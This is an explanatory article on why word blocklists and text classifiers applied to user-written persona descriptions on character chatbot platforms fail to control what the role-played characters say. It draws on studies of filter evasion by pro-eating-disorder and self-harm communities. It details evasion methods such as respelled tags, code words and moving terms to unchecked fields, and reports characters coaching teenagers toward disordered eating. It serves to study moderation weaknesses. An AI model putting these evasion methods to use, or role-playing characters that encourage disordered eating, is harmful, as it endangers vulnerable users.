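# Why word and classifier filters on persona descriptions fail to control role-played chatbot behavior

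## How user-made characters work and where a platform can check them

A character platform is an online service where users create chatbots for one another. A creator describes a real or imaginary person, and a large language model (a program trained to continue text) plays that person in conversation. The chatbot is called a character, and everything its creator wrote to define it, including its name and instructions, is its persona description. The best-known platform is Character.AI, which two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded in 2021. JanitorAI, SpicyChat and Chai work similarly. Replika is not a character platform because it gives each user a single companion.

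Platforms check the text of user-made characters because strangers write it. A lexical filter blocks text that contains certain words or spellings, usually with a blocklist. A text classifier is a trained model that scores text for a category of harm. Either can run on a persona description before anyone has talked to the character. It is much less clear whether such a check controls what the character later says. This matters because journalists have found characters that coach teenagers toward disordered eating.

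Most of the evidence concerns Character.AI, which has filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and plans to seek a buyer under court supervision, according to the company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The platform is still running, but the company will wind it down if no suitable bid arrives. Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with characters since 25 November 2025, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. That restriction is voluntary. Forty state attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse such measures, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

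### What a creator writes

The largest collection of persona descriptions comes from Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI. Between April and August 2025, they scraped 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators, starting from Character.AI's site map and then following each creator's page to their other public characters. The collection covers roughly a third of the platform's total of about 18 million characters and leaves out private ones.

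The creation page has five text fields.

| Field | Required | Limit in characters of text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | 20 | What the character goes by in chat |
| Tagline | No | 50 | A short line that helps people find the character |
| Description | No | 500 | Up to a paragraph of detail |
| Greeting | Yes | 4,096 | The opening message of a new conversation |
| Definition | No | 32,000 | Backstory and instructions on how to behave and reply |

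(The platform's "Description" field is thus only a small part of the persona description in the sense used here.)

A complete character can consist of a name and a one-line greeting, which gives a filter almost no text to check. The name alone may still be enough for the model to produce a whole personality. Kieserman and colleagues found that 57% of a random sample of 1,000 English-language characters included someone from an existing game, show or book, and a model trained on text about such a character can add traits the creator never typed. A creator can also fill the definition with 32,000 characters of text, about 87% of the total that the five fields allow.

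Checking the text once is also not enough, because it can change. Creators can reopen a character and overwrite all of its text, which TechRadar's *How to delete a character from Character AI* recommends to people who want to get rid of one, so a filter has to run again at every edit. Creators can also tick a box that makes the model generate a new variation of the greeting for each chat, so even the opening line differs slightly from the text the filter checked.

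Creators deliberately write a lot of dark material. Besides the random sample, Kieserman and colleagues analyzed 1,468 of the most popular characters. They labeled 22% of the popular characters and 12% of the random sample as violent or abusive. Phrases such as "will kill for you" appeared in plots that were plainly romances. They found obsessive or controlling attachment in 18% and 9%, respectively. They note that the language was seldom graphic. A filter therefore has to distinguish the dangerous characters from many ordinary melodramatic ones that use much of the same vocabulary.

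### How the text reaches the model

A language model does not retain a character between messages, so each time the user sends one, the platform's software assembles one long text, called the prompt. The model continues this text with the character's next line. The prompt must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

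In 2024, Character.AI published *Prompt Poet*, a software package for assembling prompts. Its documentation describes the finished prompt as a function of a template, the data that fills it and a token limit. In the package's Character.AI example, the software first writes the character's title and description, then the definition line by line, as if a narrator were speaking. It then adds text about the user's own persona, any message the user has pinned, the conversation so far, and finally the character's name with a colon to cue the model's reply. The company may have changed its template since.

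When the prompt grows too long, the software in the documentation's demonstration drops the oldest chat messages and keeps the opening instructions. Chai uses a similar rule, which Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained* describes for people who submit models to the platform. The persona text always stays in the context window, but it can fill at most half of it, or 256 tokens of the default 512, and the software cuts any excess from the end. As the real conversation grows, the software trims the creator's example conversation from the top.

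So the persona description stays in the prompt throughout a chat, but its share of the prompt falls. The rest is added after the creator saves the character. It comes from the user and from the model, whose replies go back into the prompt for the next turn. Users can also choose information for a character to always remember, according to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families.

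Kieserman and colleagues tested which fields reach the model. They made 40 copies of one character and stated its age, 21, in a single field of each: the tagline in ten copies, the description in ten, the greeting in ten and the definition in ten. They asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer. All four fields evidently reach the model, so a filter that skips one of them leaves some of the model's input unchecked.

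Another 50 copies had conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined which age the character gave, and characters with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in the text. One character answered the age question almost flirtatiously. The tests covered only one question about one fact, so they are weak evidence about behavior in general. But age is about the simplest thing a persona description can specify, and even so the text did not always determine the answer.

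### Who can see what

Characters on Character.AI are public unless the creator chooses otherwise. An unlisted character does not appear in search, but anyone with the link can open it. Only the creator can open a private one. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, looked at 16 popular platforms and found that a typical profile page shows a plain-text introduction, some tags and a count of past chats. The full definition is hidden on most platforms and for most characters. On Character.AI, the creator uses a checkbox to choose whether to show it. A user deciding whether to open a chat may therefore know the name, the greeting and a sentence or two about the character, but nothing in the definition, which is the longest field.

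Creators know the whole persona description but cannot read the messages that other people exchange with their character, according to the how-to site Nerds Chalk in *Can Character AI see your chats?* Kieserman and colleagues observed that some creators put disclaimers in their greetings saying they do not fully control what the character might say.

Only the company has both a character's definition and its conversations. It keeps enough conversations for them to count as an asset in the bankruptcy. State officials say the proposed sale would include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*).

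### Where a check can sit

A platform can intervene at six points between the creator's first draft and a complaint about the finished character.

| Checking point | What the check examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Creation and editing | The persona description | The conversations |
| Search and listing | Name, tags, adult-content label | Characters that people reach by link |
| User message | What the user has just typed | The reply |
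| Model reply | One generated message | Harm that builds up over many messages |
| Whole conversation | All messages so far | Whatever happened before the check ran |
| User report | The character or chat that someone flags | Everything nobody flags |

Kieserman and colleagues verified that Character.AI ran a basic keyword filter during character creation, which blocked terms such as slurs and profanity. They also found a character whose text openly described it as a "pedophile". They reported it to the company, but it was still online several months later, which they take as a sign of inconsistent enforcement. One character cannot show how often the filter fails, and the creator may, for instance, have saved the text before the word was added to the list. The case is still informative because the creator had disguised nothing, and neither the filter nor the user report kept the character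 off the platform.

Character.AI has described its moderation methods in general terms. In November 2024 Futurism, a technology news site, asked the company about characters that promoted eating disorders. Character.AI replied that its staff moderated the "hundreds of thousands" of characters created each day, proactively and after user reports, with "industry-standard blocklists and custom blocklists that we regularly expend". It removed some of the characters the reporters flagged and left others up. The company used much the same wording about blocklists when Futurism asked why a group of Harry Potter characters had vanished.

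Character.AI's current language is vaguer. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, quotes the Community Guidelines as of May 2026 in its *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*. The quoted clause refers to "automated moderation and human review" and to models "designed with filters and limits", but does not mention blocklists. ConductAtlas (2026) found the same text in October. Character.AI's Safety Center page is no more specific about systems or thresholds, according to ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Framework Disclosure*. An outsider cannot tell whether the company has replaced its blocklists with something better or has only stopped mentioning them.

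Search filters rely more on labels than on content. Most of the platforms Wei and colleagues examined let users hide characters by gender and hide those the platform has marked as adult. These filters affect who finds a character without changing the character itself.

The next three points are in the conversation itself. Character.AI promised in late 2024 to improve its "detection, response, and intervention related to user inputs", as Futurism reported, which means checking the user's messages. The platform also checks replies. Reddit users complained that a filter would cut off a character's answer halfway through, sometimes over a kiss, while others posted sexually explicit chats that the filter had not stopped. Checking generated replies, one at a time or across a whole conversation, is called output monitoring. It is also common outside character platforms. OpenAI's *How we identify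 problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, completions (the model's replies) and uploads among the things the company's automated tools scan in ChatGPT and in GPTs, the custom versions that users build.

### What it would mean for a filter to control behavior

The rules platforms want to enforce are mostly about conduct. JanitorAI allows a character with a history of self-harm in a serious story if the portrayal does not glamorize or encourage self-harm, and it forbids anyone to use the theme to pressure another user. Character.AI prohibits promoting, glorifying or encouraging eating disorders. One character could follow such a rule while another with nearly the same persona description breaks it, depending on what each tells a user who has stopped eating.

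A filter on persona descriptions controls behavior if harmful conversations are rare among the characters it lets through, and clearly rarer than they would be without the filter. This rate is P(harmful conversation | character passed). People who build filters more often report P(blocked | description breaks the rules), the share of violating descriptions that the filter catches. A filter can catch all of them while the rate of harmful conversations among the remaining characters hardly changes.

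How much harm a persona filter can prevent depends on how much of the harm comes from characters whose text openly promotes it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform hosts 10,000 conversations. In 100 of them, the character's text openly promotes harm, and 60 of those conversations turn harmful. The other 9,900 involve characters with unremarkable text, and 2% of them, or 198, also turn harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all conversations that are harmful, is 2.58%. If a perfect filter removed every openly harmful character, the rate among the remaining conversations would be 2%, and 198 of the original 258 harmful conversations would still take place. If only one in 10,000 conversations with unremarkable characters turned harmful, the same filter would remove nearly all the harm.

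Harmful messages can be rare as a share of a character's output and still be numerous if the character is popular, and traffic is extremely uneven. The median character in the collection by Kieserman and colleagues had 733 interactions, the platform's count of messages exchanged with all users. Among the most popular characters, the median was about 28.8 million. If one message in a million were harmful, a character with that many interactions would have produced about 29 harmful messages.

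## How keyword and classifier filters read a description

A filter takes a persona description, or one field of it, and returns a verdict or a score. The simplest filters check the words against a list. The most elaborate ones give the text to a language model together with the platform's rules. To compare them, suppose a platform bans the made-up word "flanter", which stands for some activity that characters must not encourage.

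### Matching the letters

With an exact blocklist, the software splits the description into words, converts them to lower case and looks each one up. If a word matches, the platform can show the creator which word to change. A list that contains only "flanter" misses "flanters", "flannter" and any other unlisted form. Searching inside longer words would catch the plural, but then a ban on "ant" would block "planter".

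Pattern matching replaces each entry with a formula, usually a regular expression, that describes many spellings of a word. The pattern `fl+[a4]n+t+[e3]rs?` allows repeated consonants, a "4" for the "a", a "3" for the "e" and an optional final "s". The software searches the raw text for any stretch that fits and returns its position. One entry covers "flannter", "fl4nt3r" and the plural. Someone still has to foresee each kind of change and write it into the pattern for every word on the list.

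Normalization undoes disguised spelling once for the whole list. Before any lookup, the software strips accents and invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and turns digits into the letters they resemble. The cleaned text then goes to the blocklist or another check. Cleaning also damages ordinary text ("4 cats" becomes "a cats"), so checking both the original and cleaned versions is safer. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a company report on a Polish safety classifier, describes adding a cleaning step before the trained model. With that step, disguised spelling changed the model's verdict about two-thirds less often.

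Edit distance catches misspellings that no conversion table lists. The distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

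where c is 0 if the two current letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. "Phlanter" is two edits from "flanter": replace the "f" with a "p" and insert an "h". The filter computes this number for each word in the description against each word on the list, and blocks the text if any number is at or below a threshold.

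| Threshold | Respellings it adds | Innocent words it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flannter, flantr | flatter, planter |
| 2 | fl4nt3r, phlanter | later, faster, banter, lantern |
| 3 | phlantur | after, water, winter, letter, filter |

At a threshold of two edits, the platform would block a character for saying "see you later", because "later" is two edits from "flanter". Exempting dictionary words fixes most of this, but it also exempts any real word that people adopt as a code. If they start saying "umbrella" instead of "flanter", the distance is eight, the largest possible for two words of those lengths, so comparing letters won't connect them.

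### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the platform has 1,000 descriptions, and 50 of them encourage flanter under one spelling or another. With invented counts, two thresholds might perform like this:

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating and blocked (true positives, TP) | 30 | 45 |
| Violating but passed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 5 |
| Innocent but blocked (false positives, FP) | 10 | 105 |
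| Innocent and passed (true negatives) | 940 | 845 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocked descriptions that broke the rule. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of violating descriptions that the filter blocked. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. The looser threshold catches 15 more violations but also blocks 95 more descriptions that broke no rule. F1 is higher for the stricter threshold, but a platform whose staff review every flagged description might reasonably choose the looser one.

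Language models face the same trade-off. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested five of them on Chinese-language Google Maps reviews, some of which hid complaints in coded wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.67, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.80. To build the test set, the researchers searched mainly with a growing dictionary of known coded phrases and checked every hit by hand. Excluding their pilot sample, about 880 of the roughly 2,350 reviews they retrieved were coded, so the search had a precision of about 0.37.

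A useless filter can also get a high F1 score if the test set is unbalanced. In one benchmark that Górski and colleagues used, 97% of the texts concerned crime. A program that simply labels every text as crime scores an F1 of 0.91 there, with all categories pooled. Precision falls as violations become rarer, so a figure from a balanced test set is usually too high for a platform where most descriptions are fine.

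### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word or a passage. A model learns embeddings from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The filter computes the cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), between the embedding u of the description, or of each word in it, and the embedding v of a banned term. The similarity is close to 1 when u and v point in nearly the same direction, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. This can connect "umbrella" with "flanter" if the model learned from text in which people used "umbrella" to mean "flanter". The filter is bad at distinguishing attitudes toward a topic, because descriptions such as "How I gave up flanter" and "Why you should take up flanter" will probably have similar embeddings.

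A trained text classifier learns that difference from thousands of texts that people have labeled as violating or acceptable. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The classifier then gives each new description a score between 0 and 1 in each category, and the platform decides how high a score must be to block the description. *Reading Between the Signs* (2025) suggests how much the labels contribute. The study trained Llama-3-8B to find posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or behavior. The trained model reached an F1 of 0.96 overall and 0.88 on a harder set that included texts about suicide that were not disclosures. With only a prompt, Llama 3 found at most 34% of the disclosures.

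A classifier can still fail if its threshold is poorly chosen. Górski and colleagues fitted their threshold on a benchmark with almost no safe text, and the classifier then flagged every safe text as crime.

A classifier is also limited to the categories in its training data, so a new rule usually requires new labels. A language model can apply a written policy directly, so the platform can change a rule by editing the policy text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) puts an instruction, the policy and the content in one prompt. The model estimates the probability of a violation and returns it with a verdict and its reasoning. The content in the paper's example includes an account's name and bio, which are much like a character's name and description.

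OpenAI released a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version classified 46.3% of test items correctly under several policies at once. This measure is strict, since one wrong verdict fails the whole item, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored only 43.2%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model working from the policy alone. Because running such a model on every text is slow and expensive, OpenAI internally uses smaller classifiers to select which texts a similar model examines. A description that the smaller classifiers rate as harmless may therefore never reach the more capable model.

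The written policy does not fully determine the verdict either. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that models are sensitive to a prompt's structure and formatting, so two faithful versions of the same rule may give different results. Neumann and Turk (2026) also argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that rules in a prompt cannot fully control a model's behavior.

### False positives on recovery, treatment and fiction

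People who are recovering from an eating disorder write about many of the same things as people who promote one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted TikTok hashtags that users had respelled to avoid moderation. One appeared 61 times, and 55 of those times it stood beside a recovery tag. Another did so 69 times out of 138. A better detector of respellings would have hit these posts too. (A recovery tag doesn't prove that a post is helpful, of course.)

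The same uncertainty affects trained classifiers. *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) describes an image and text classifier that labeled 128 of 447 posts from Reddit's recovery forums as pro-eating-disorder. The paper cites earlier studies that found such material in recovery communities, so some of the 128 labels were probably right. Without human review of each post, the false positive rate is unknown.

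Whether a classifier flags clinical language depends largely on its list of categories. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation models on 258 counseling transcripts. OpenAI's model flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine-tenths of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category for medical, legal and financial advice, and giving advice is a routine part of counseling. The two models that flagged less also missed most of the therapist responses that human annotators considered toxic or inappropriate. OpenAI's found 9% of them and ShieldGemma found 3%.

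Word lists handle fiction poorly because stories often contain threats, sex and swearing. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used such a list to look for abuse in users' messages to chatbots. Some long messages contained pasted books, stories or code, so the researchers added a rule to discount them. The rule removed 24.9% of the flags for threats and 21.5% of those for sexual content. More elaborate systems write exceptions into their definitions. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation model that grades severity, rates a non-graphic story about a character's self-harm as less severe than content that promotes self-harm or gives instructions for it. The labeling rule for suicidal statements in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) excludes figures of speech, past intentions and song lyrics.

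Exceptions like these suit a service where users only occasionally write fiction. On a character platform, nearly every description is fiction and also serves as instructions to the model, so exempting all fiction would leave the filter almost nothing to check.

A precise rule doesn't reliably stop a language model from overreacting to wording. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave models one criterion at a time. One criterion covered prominent offensive wording and explicitly excluded mild, joking or quoted words. On a set of public comments, GPT-5.2 found 94% of the comments that met this criterion, but only 63% of its verdicts were correct because it flagged so many that didn't. Under a separate criterion for harmful intent, it found only 33% of the relevant comments, though it found 90% on another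 dataset, so this weakness varied by dataset. The labels came from GPT-4.1 scores, which the researchers checked against human judgments on a sample.

### How well models recognize coded words

A lexical variant is a respelled or substituted word that a community uses in place of a moderated one. Pro-eating-disorder communities have used such variants for years. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. The only task was to detect whether a post contained coded language. They also gave the language models a list of 11 ways to encode a meaning.

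| Method | Accuracy | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings compared with known terms | 0.515 | – |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.681 | – |
| Classifier using letter sequences | 0.684 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.832 |

Of the posts, 44.8% contained coded language, so a program that labeled every post as free of it would have scored 0.552 and beaten the word embeddings. The two classifiers were tested on posts collected with search words absent from their training data, as a filter would be when a community changes its vocabulary. Language models did clearly better. With the list, GPT-5.4 caught 94% of posts with altered spellings, but 71% of posts that used an existing expression with a new meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues advise against blocking posts automatically on this basis because vulnerable people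 also use coded language to protect themselves.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found a similar gap in an experiment on COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of statements at the heaviest level of one kind of respelling, but replacing an average of 2.7 words with code words hid half the statements from it. The model had mostly lost the meaning by then, since even after a single substitution it could recover the original word only 40% of the time.

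Coded messages are easier to interpret in context. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, picked 100 especially obscure messages from Discord chats related to cybercrime. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B explained 37 correctly when it saw only the message and 58 when it also saw the 20 messages before and after. It often went wrong where a coded phrase had a plausible innocent meaning. Human readers averaged only 2.7 correct answers without the surrounding messages and 5.3 with them. They reached 62.7 only with the full channel history, web searches and some help from a language model. A one-line persona description has no such context, so sending it to a human moderator may not help much unless the moderator already knows the community.

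*JiraiBench* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to eating-disorder moderation. It uses Chinese and Japanese posts from an online subculture whose members discuss eating disorders, self-harm and overdoses, partly in coded language. Models had to decide whether each post described the writer's own behavior, somebody else's or neither. On Chinese eating-disorder posts with Chinese prompts, DeepSeek-v3 had an average F1 across the labels of 0.42 and Qwen2.5 had 0.47, against 0.30 for random guessing. Training Qwen2.5 on 3,000 of the Chinese posts raised its score to 0.65. GPT-4o refused to label the posts under any of the prompts. These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher, but the gain from training suggests that much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar usage.

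### Misread words and harmless words

All these experiments concern words that a filter misreads. An informed person would see that the description breaks the rule, but the software misses it because of a strange spelling or an unfamiliar meaning. Better normalization, newer training data or a stronger model can fix this, at least until the vocabulary changes again.

A filter can also read every word of a description correctly and find nothing objectionable. For example, a character's whole description might be "Mira, a strict coach who believes in discipline and never lets you quit." This contains no coded words, and it would suit a running coach, a piano teacher, or a character who pushes people into flanter. An exact blocklist would pass it, and so would a perfect language model with the platform's full rules, because the description doesn't break them.

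A reviewer who knows all the relevant slang can tell the two failures apart by checking whether the description violates the policy. If it does, the filter misread the description; otherwise, a better filter reading the same text will not help. The same filter gives two characters with identical descriptions the same result, however differently they behave. The platform could ban all strict coaches, but that would also remove harmless characters such as piano teachers.

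Harmful content with harmless wording is a general problem in eating-disorder moderation. In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a study based on expert interviews, most of the harmful social media content discussed fell outside the explicit forms that automated moderation targets. It could reinforce disordered eating through its framing or a vulnerable viewer's interpretation. The study covers finished posts, which a moderator can see in full, whereas a filter may check a persona description before any harmful content exists.

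## How pro-eating-disorder and self-harm communities changed their words

Pro-eating-disorder communities are online groups that present disordered eating as a way of life. *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps* dates them to websites and discussion forums of the 1990s. Since 2012, large platforms have tried to contain these communities, and those that discuss self-harm, by restricting particular words. Researchers have tracked the vocabulary of both ever since, leaving a long record of how people respond when a platform filters their words.

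### What the platforms restricted

In February 2012, the Huffington Post published a widely read article on Tumblr blogs that celebrated extreme thinness. Other outlets then criticized Instagram and Pinterest, and by May all three platforms had announced measures, as Gerrard recounts in *Beyond the hashtag* (2018). The measures focused on hashtags, the labels starting with "#" that people add to a post so that strangers can find it. Gerrard says the platforms chose hashtags partly because they were convenient to moderate. Users had already sorted the material by tagging it, software was poor at judging photographs, and human moderators could read a tag in the few seconds they had for each post.

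All three platforms began showing a notice offering help when someone searched for certain tags. Instagram also blocked some searches. By the time of Gerrard's study, some restricted tags returned nothing, some returned only 36 "top posts", and others produced a message saying there were no posts yet. None of the platforms published a full list of restricted terms, which changed from day to day.

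Instagram filtered blocked tags out of search, though the literature usually calls these restrictions bans. People could still post a blocked tag, according to Georgia Tech's news release *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, but the tag no longer led anyone to the post. A member who respelled the tag got the post back into the search results.

### Hundreds of new spellings

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), the main study of what happened next, covers 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Its title is a lexical variant of the blocked tag "thighgap", with one letter changed and one added.

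Instagram's block also applied to researchers, so they could not look up the blocked tags directly. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) reuses the data and describes how the team collected it. The team started from nine eating-disorder tags that still worked, gathered posts for 30 days and listed the 222 most popular related tags. After removing ambiguous tags and those about recovery, they had 72, which they used to find 6.5 million posts. Among the 200 most popular tags in those posts, 17 had been blocked or put behind an advisory by Instagram, and these became the root tags. For each root, the team wrote a loose search pattern that required some of its letters in order, then judged by hand whether each match was a variant.

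They found 672 variants, or about 40 per root. "Thighgap" alone had 107. The variants grew more complex over the period. By the end of 2014, the 17 roots and their variants appeared in about 2.4 million of the collected posts, and 51% of those had a variant and no root tag. Chancellor said in the news release that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". That seems too strong, since the other 49% of posts had at least one root. But some of those posts predate the block, and some roots carried only an advisory and still worked in search.

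Stewart and colleagues counted the single-character edits between each variant and its root, a measure some filters also use. They left out variants more than four edits away because those had too few posts.

| Edits from the root | Different variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

A filter that matched any word within two edits of a root would have caught the 474 variants in the first two rows, but it would also have caught many harmless words and missed the other 158 variants. It would have become less useful every month, because the odds that a post contained a four-edit variant rose by about 4% a week, while one-edit variants became very slightly less common.

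These figures overstate the disguise. Two of the three most common variants in the first row are "bulimic" and the plural "eatingdisorders", which people would write even without a filter. The most common variant at three edits is #secretsociety123, which is the blocked tag "secretsociety" with three digits at the end. A program that searches inside longer words would catch it. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how hard a word is to recognize.

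In another respect, the figures are too low, because the search patterns could only find variants that resemble their roots and missed any word that replaced a root entirely. The figures also exclude posts that users or Instagram had deleted before the researchers collected the data in late 2014.

### Who respelled the tags

Earlier research on other online communities had found that newcomers pick up new words and then keep them, even after the words go out of fashion. On Instagram, Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers used variants most but gave them up as they stayed. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a post contains a variant:

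log-odds = constant + 0.00529 × (weeks since the block) − 0.00456 × (weeks since the member's first post) + 0.00294 × (weeks until the member's last post)

One week later, the same member is a week further from the block and from their first post, and a week closer to their last. The log-odds of using a variant change by 0.00529 − 0.00456 − 0.00294 = −0.00221, so the odds fall by about 0.2%. Each member drifted slowly back toward ordinary spelling, but the community as a whole moved away from it because new arrivals kept bringing in more variants. Members who stayed for at least ten weeks were also about 4% more likely to use a variant than those who left sooner.

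The paper offers three possible explanations. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own with an especially odd spelling. Or they may have been returning users who had grown more cautious after Instagram removed their earlier accounts. The data cannot rule out this last explanation, because they show only each account's first post with one of the tags. In all three cases, a word list built from long-standing members' vocabulary will be out of date.

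### Whether the block caused the respelling

Odd spellings have uses besides evading filters. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, a study of self-harm groups, notes that slang strengthens a group's identity, helps new members gain acceptance, and keeps outsiders from understanding. A community might therefore develop its own spellings even on a platform with no filters.

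Stewart and colleagues used Twitter, which had not restricted the tags, as a comparison. Of 4,043 sampled tweets with a root tag or a variant, 15.0% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. On Instagram, the average share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the block than before it. On Twitter, the difference was 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Only 23 of the tweets had a variant more than one edit from its root. These tweets averaged about 70 characters, half of Twitter's limit at the time, so lack of space does not explain why such variants were so rare.

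The comparison has weaknesses. The Twitter sample is small and begins in January 2012, only about three months before the block. Instagram never gave an exact date for the block, so the researchers estimated it as 1 April. Instagram's users were also slightly more likely to be women. But the deeper respelling appeared only on Instagram, and a general fashion for strange spellings should have reached Twitter too, so the block very probably caused most of it.

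### Self-harm tags and ordinary words

Instagram also blocked searches for the plain self-harm tag. Megan Moreno, a physician in Seattle, told the local radio station KNKX that users added a letter to the tag. When Instagram blocked the new spelling, they added another.

*Secret Society 123* (Moreno, Ton and colleagues, 2016) used one of these lengthened spellings to find 201 public posts, then examined their other tags. It identified ten ambiguous tags that people used for self-harm. Some were respellings, but others were ordinary English words with a private meaning, so a program can't detect them by their similarity to a blocked word. Only a third of the relevant tags triggered Instagram's advisory.

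Search results for one popular Instagram tag, which covered self-harm and mental illness more broadly, grew from about 900,000 to over 1.5 million in 150 days, according to *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a systematic review. This growth is hard to interpret because search totals accumulate as long as posts stay online, Instagram itself was growing, and the study's summary gives no figure for an unrelated tag over the same period.

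Blocking a tag that is also an ordinary word hides the posts of everyone who uses it innocently. Liba Rubenstein, then head of social impact at Tumblr, made this point in BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags* about a tag that was also a common first name. Rubenstein also argued that "removing the content doesn't remove the issue."

### Posts without tags

All these studies found their posts through tags, so they missed members who didn't use them. Gerrard looked for those members by opening new accounts and avoiding tag searches. Instagram users could still search account names and biographies for well-known pro-eating-disorder terms, and Gerrard found 96 accounts this way, 74 of them public. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed eating-disorder topics and found another 50 users through blogs that Tumblr recommended.

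Only 561 of 1,612 Instagram posts and 218 of 1,000 Tumblr posts had hashtags, about 30% overall. Gerrard concludes that tags were not especially important to these users, probably because they knew platforms were watching them. That may be right, but the study has no figure for how often the same users tagged posts before 2012, or how often people who post about other things do, so some of these users may never have used tags much at all.

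Members also recognized each other in other ways. Many of their photographs had a washed-out or black-and-white look. Their biographies listed body measurements with abbreviations that fitness accounts also used, so only the numbers distinguished the two. Some users wrote that they were "not-pro-anything", apparently to reassure moderators. Gerrard took a long time to learn these signals and admits that some readings could be wrong.

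A word list cannot match a photograph without text, but these communities had not given up words entirely. Gerrard found the Instagram accounts because their names or biographies contained recognizable terms. Some of the vocabulary had stayed in, or moved to, a field that the search block did not cover.

Users also needed tags less because the platforms' recommendation systems showed them related content without a search. Pinterest emailed Gerrard suggestions almost daily. When Gerrard followed the topic "bulimia" on Tumblr, the site displayed a cheerful automated message directly beneath the notice offering help, promising that "all the best things about bulimia" would show up on the dashboard.

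Much of this material has since moved to TikTok, according to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, and TikTok chooses most of what people see there. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, obtained a month of viewing data from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders. On average, TikTok showed each person 5,871 videos, including 139 with recovery tags and 39 with pro-eating-disorder tags. People who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a rank correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much they watched. About a quarter of the tagged videos the researchers identified had both kinds of tag. In a separate sample of 250 posts with recovery tags, half contained something that reinforced disordered eating.

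Neither kind of video was associated with symptom severity, although the sample was too small to detect modest effects. The study shows more clearly that a recovery tag is a poor guide to a video's content, even when a filter identifies the tag correctly.

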